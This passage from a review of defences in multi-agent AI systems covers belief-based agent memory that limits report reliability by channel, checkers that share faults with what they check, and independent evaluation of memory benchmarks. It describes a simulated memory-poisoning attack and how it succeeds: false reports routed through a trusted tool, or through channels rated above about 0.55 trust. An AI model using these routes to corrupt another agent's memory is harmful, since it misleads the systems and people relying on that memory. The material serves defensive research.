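Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, measured a related defence. (This is not the Singh who co-wrote *The Hallucination Snowball*.) Singh's memory stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with every new report. Each report has a reliability

r = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording),

so a confident tone cannot raise a report above the limit for its channel. The limit is necessary because an attacker controls the wording. When Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, the software gave them an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones.

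When a claim has two possible values, each report multiplies the odds of the value it states by r ÷ (1 − r), where r is the report's reliability. A report with a reliability of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 0.25, which makes the stated value less likely, and fifty such reports make it less likely still. At 0.6, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so enough of them will overturn any belief.

Singh simulated an attack on a fact established by four trusted reports, adding false reports through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The table shows how often the attack changed the stored belief.

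| Rule for updating the memory | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust confident wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Limit trust by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defence held when the channel's trust was 0.5 or lower and failed above about 0.55. It also failed completely when the false reports passed through a trusted tool and inherited that tool's rating. Tracing each report to its original source restored the protection in the simulation, but Singh has not built a general system for doing so. The simulation assumed that someone had already assigned the right level of trust to every channel.

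The same rule can suppress correct updates. When they arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. If a little-known website were the first to report that a journal had retracted S, the rule would raise this memory's confidence in S. A low-trust report that contradicts an important belief should therefore prompt a check of a better source, such as the journal's own page.

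### Checkers that share the sender's blind spots

A checker can fail without an attack if it relies on the same faulty tool or document as the sender. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) mathematically models a checker whose tool has the same hidden fault as the tool it checks, but does not test real agents. In the example, the writing agent's checker could miss the 10% if it used the same faulty text extractor as the research agent.

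*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) compares checking close votes between agents with checking votes at random. Checking only close votes saves money but would miss an error that all the agents copied from one source, because their vote would be unanimous. Checking some unanimous votes at random would occasionally expose such an error.

Models may also share gaps in what they know. Kim and colleagues found that most of the models they tested flagged too many papers published after the models' training data ended. Almost any judge that relies on memory would be prone to wrongly flag a new trial of Drug D.

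Giving the checker a different route to the evidence helps. It can download S itself, use another text extractor and look up the reference in a database. Kim and colleagues combined their own rule-based program with a language model that judged only the references the program could not settle. These combinations caught 97% to 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged about 4% of the valid ones. They developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they present these results as an upper bound.

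### Use outside the laboratory

The clearest example of a check in real use comes from scientific publishing. According to Kim and colleagues, the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions. ICLR rejected papers with confirmed fabricated references and reported a significant rate of false alarms. The checker examined references in submitted papers, not messages between agents, and did not test whether the sources supported the claims.

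There is much less evidence about checks between agents. As with PCM, the tests of *Epistemic Guard* come from its own developer. He or she founded the company that publishes it and labelled part of the test data. Both projects have released their code, so others can repeat the tests, but repeating them on the same data would not show how the systems perform on another company's messages. Microsoft uses VeriTrail only for research, and Figuera knew of no service that issues Sello receipts.

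Kim and colleagues come closer to an independent comparison because most of the systems they tested were other companies' models. They also tried to include two existing citation checkers, HaRC and verify-citations, but neither returned its own verdicts on enough references to be ranked.

Results for commercial memory systems show why independent tests matter. According to Singh, Zep and Mem0 reported strong scores on the LoCoMo memory benchmark, using a lenient language model to mark the answers. An independent audit by Penfield Labs found that this judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers, and that about 6.4% of the benchmark's reference answers contained errors. The same set of answers from Singh's own system scored 60.0 with a lenient judge and 32.5 on a strict measure of word overlap. The strict measure penalizes correct answers that are worded differently from the reference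 answers, so the true accuracy may lie between the two scores.
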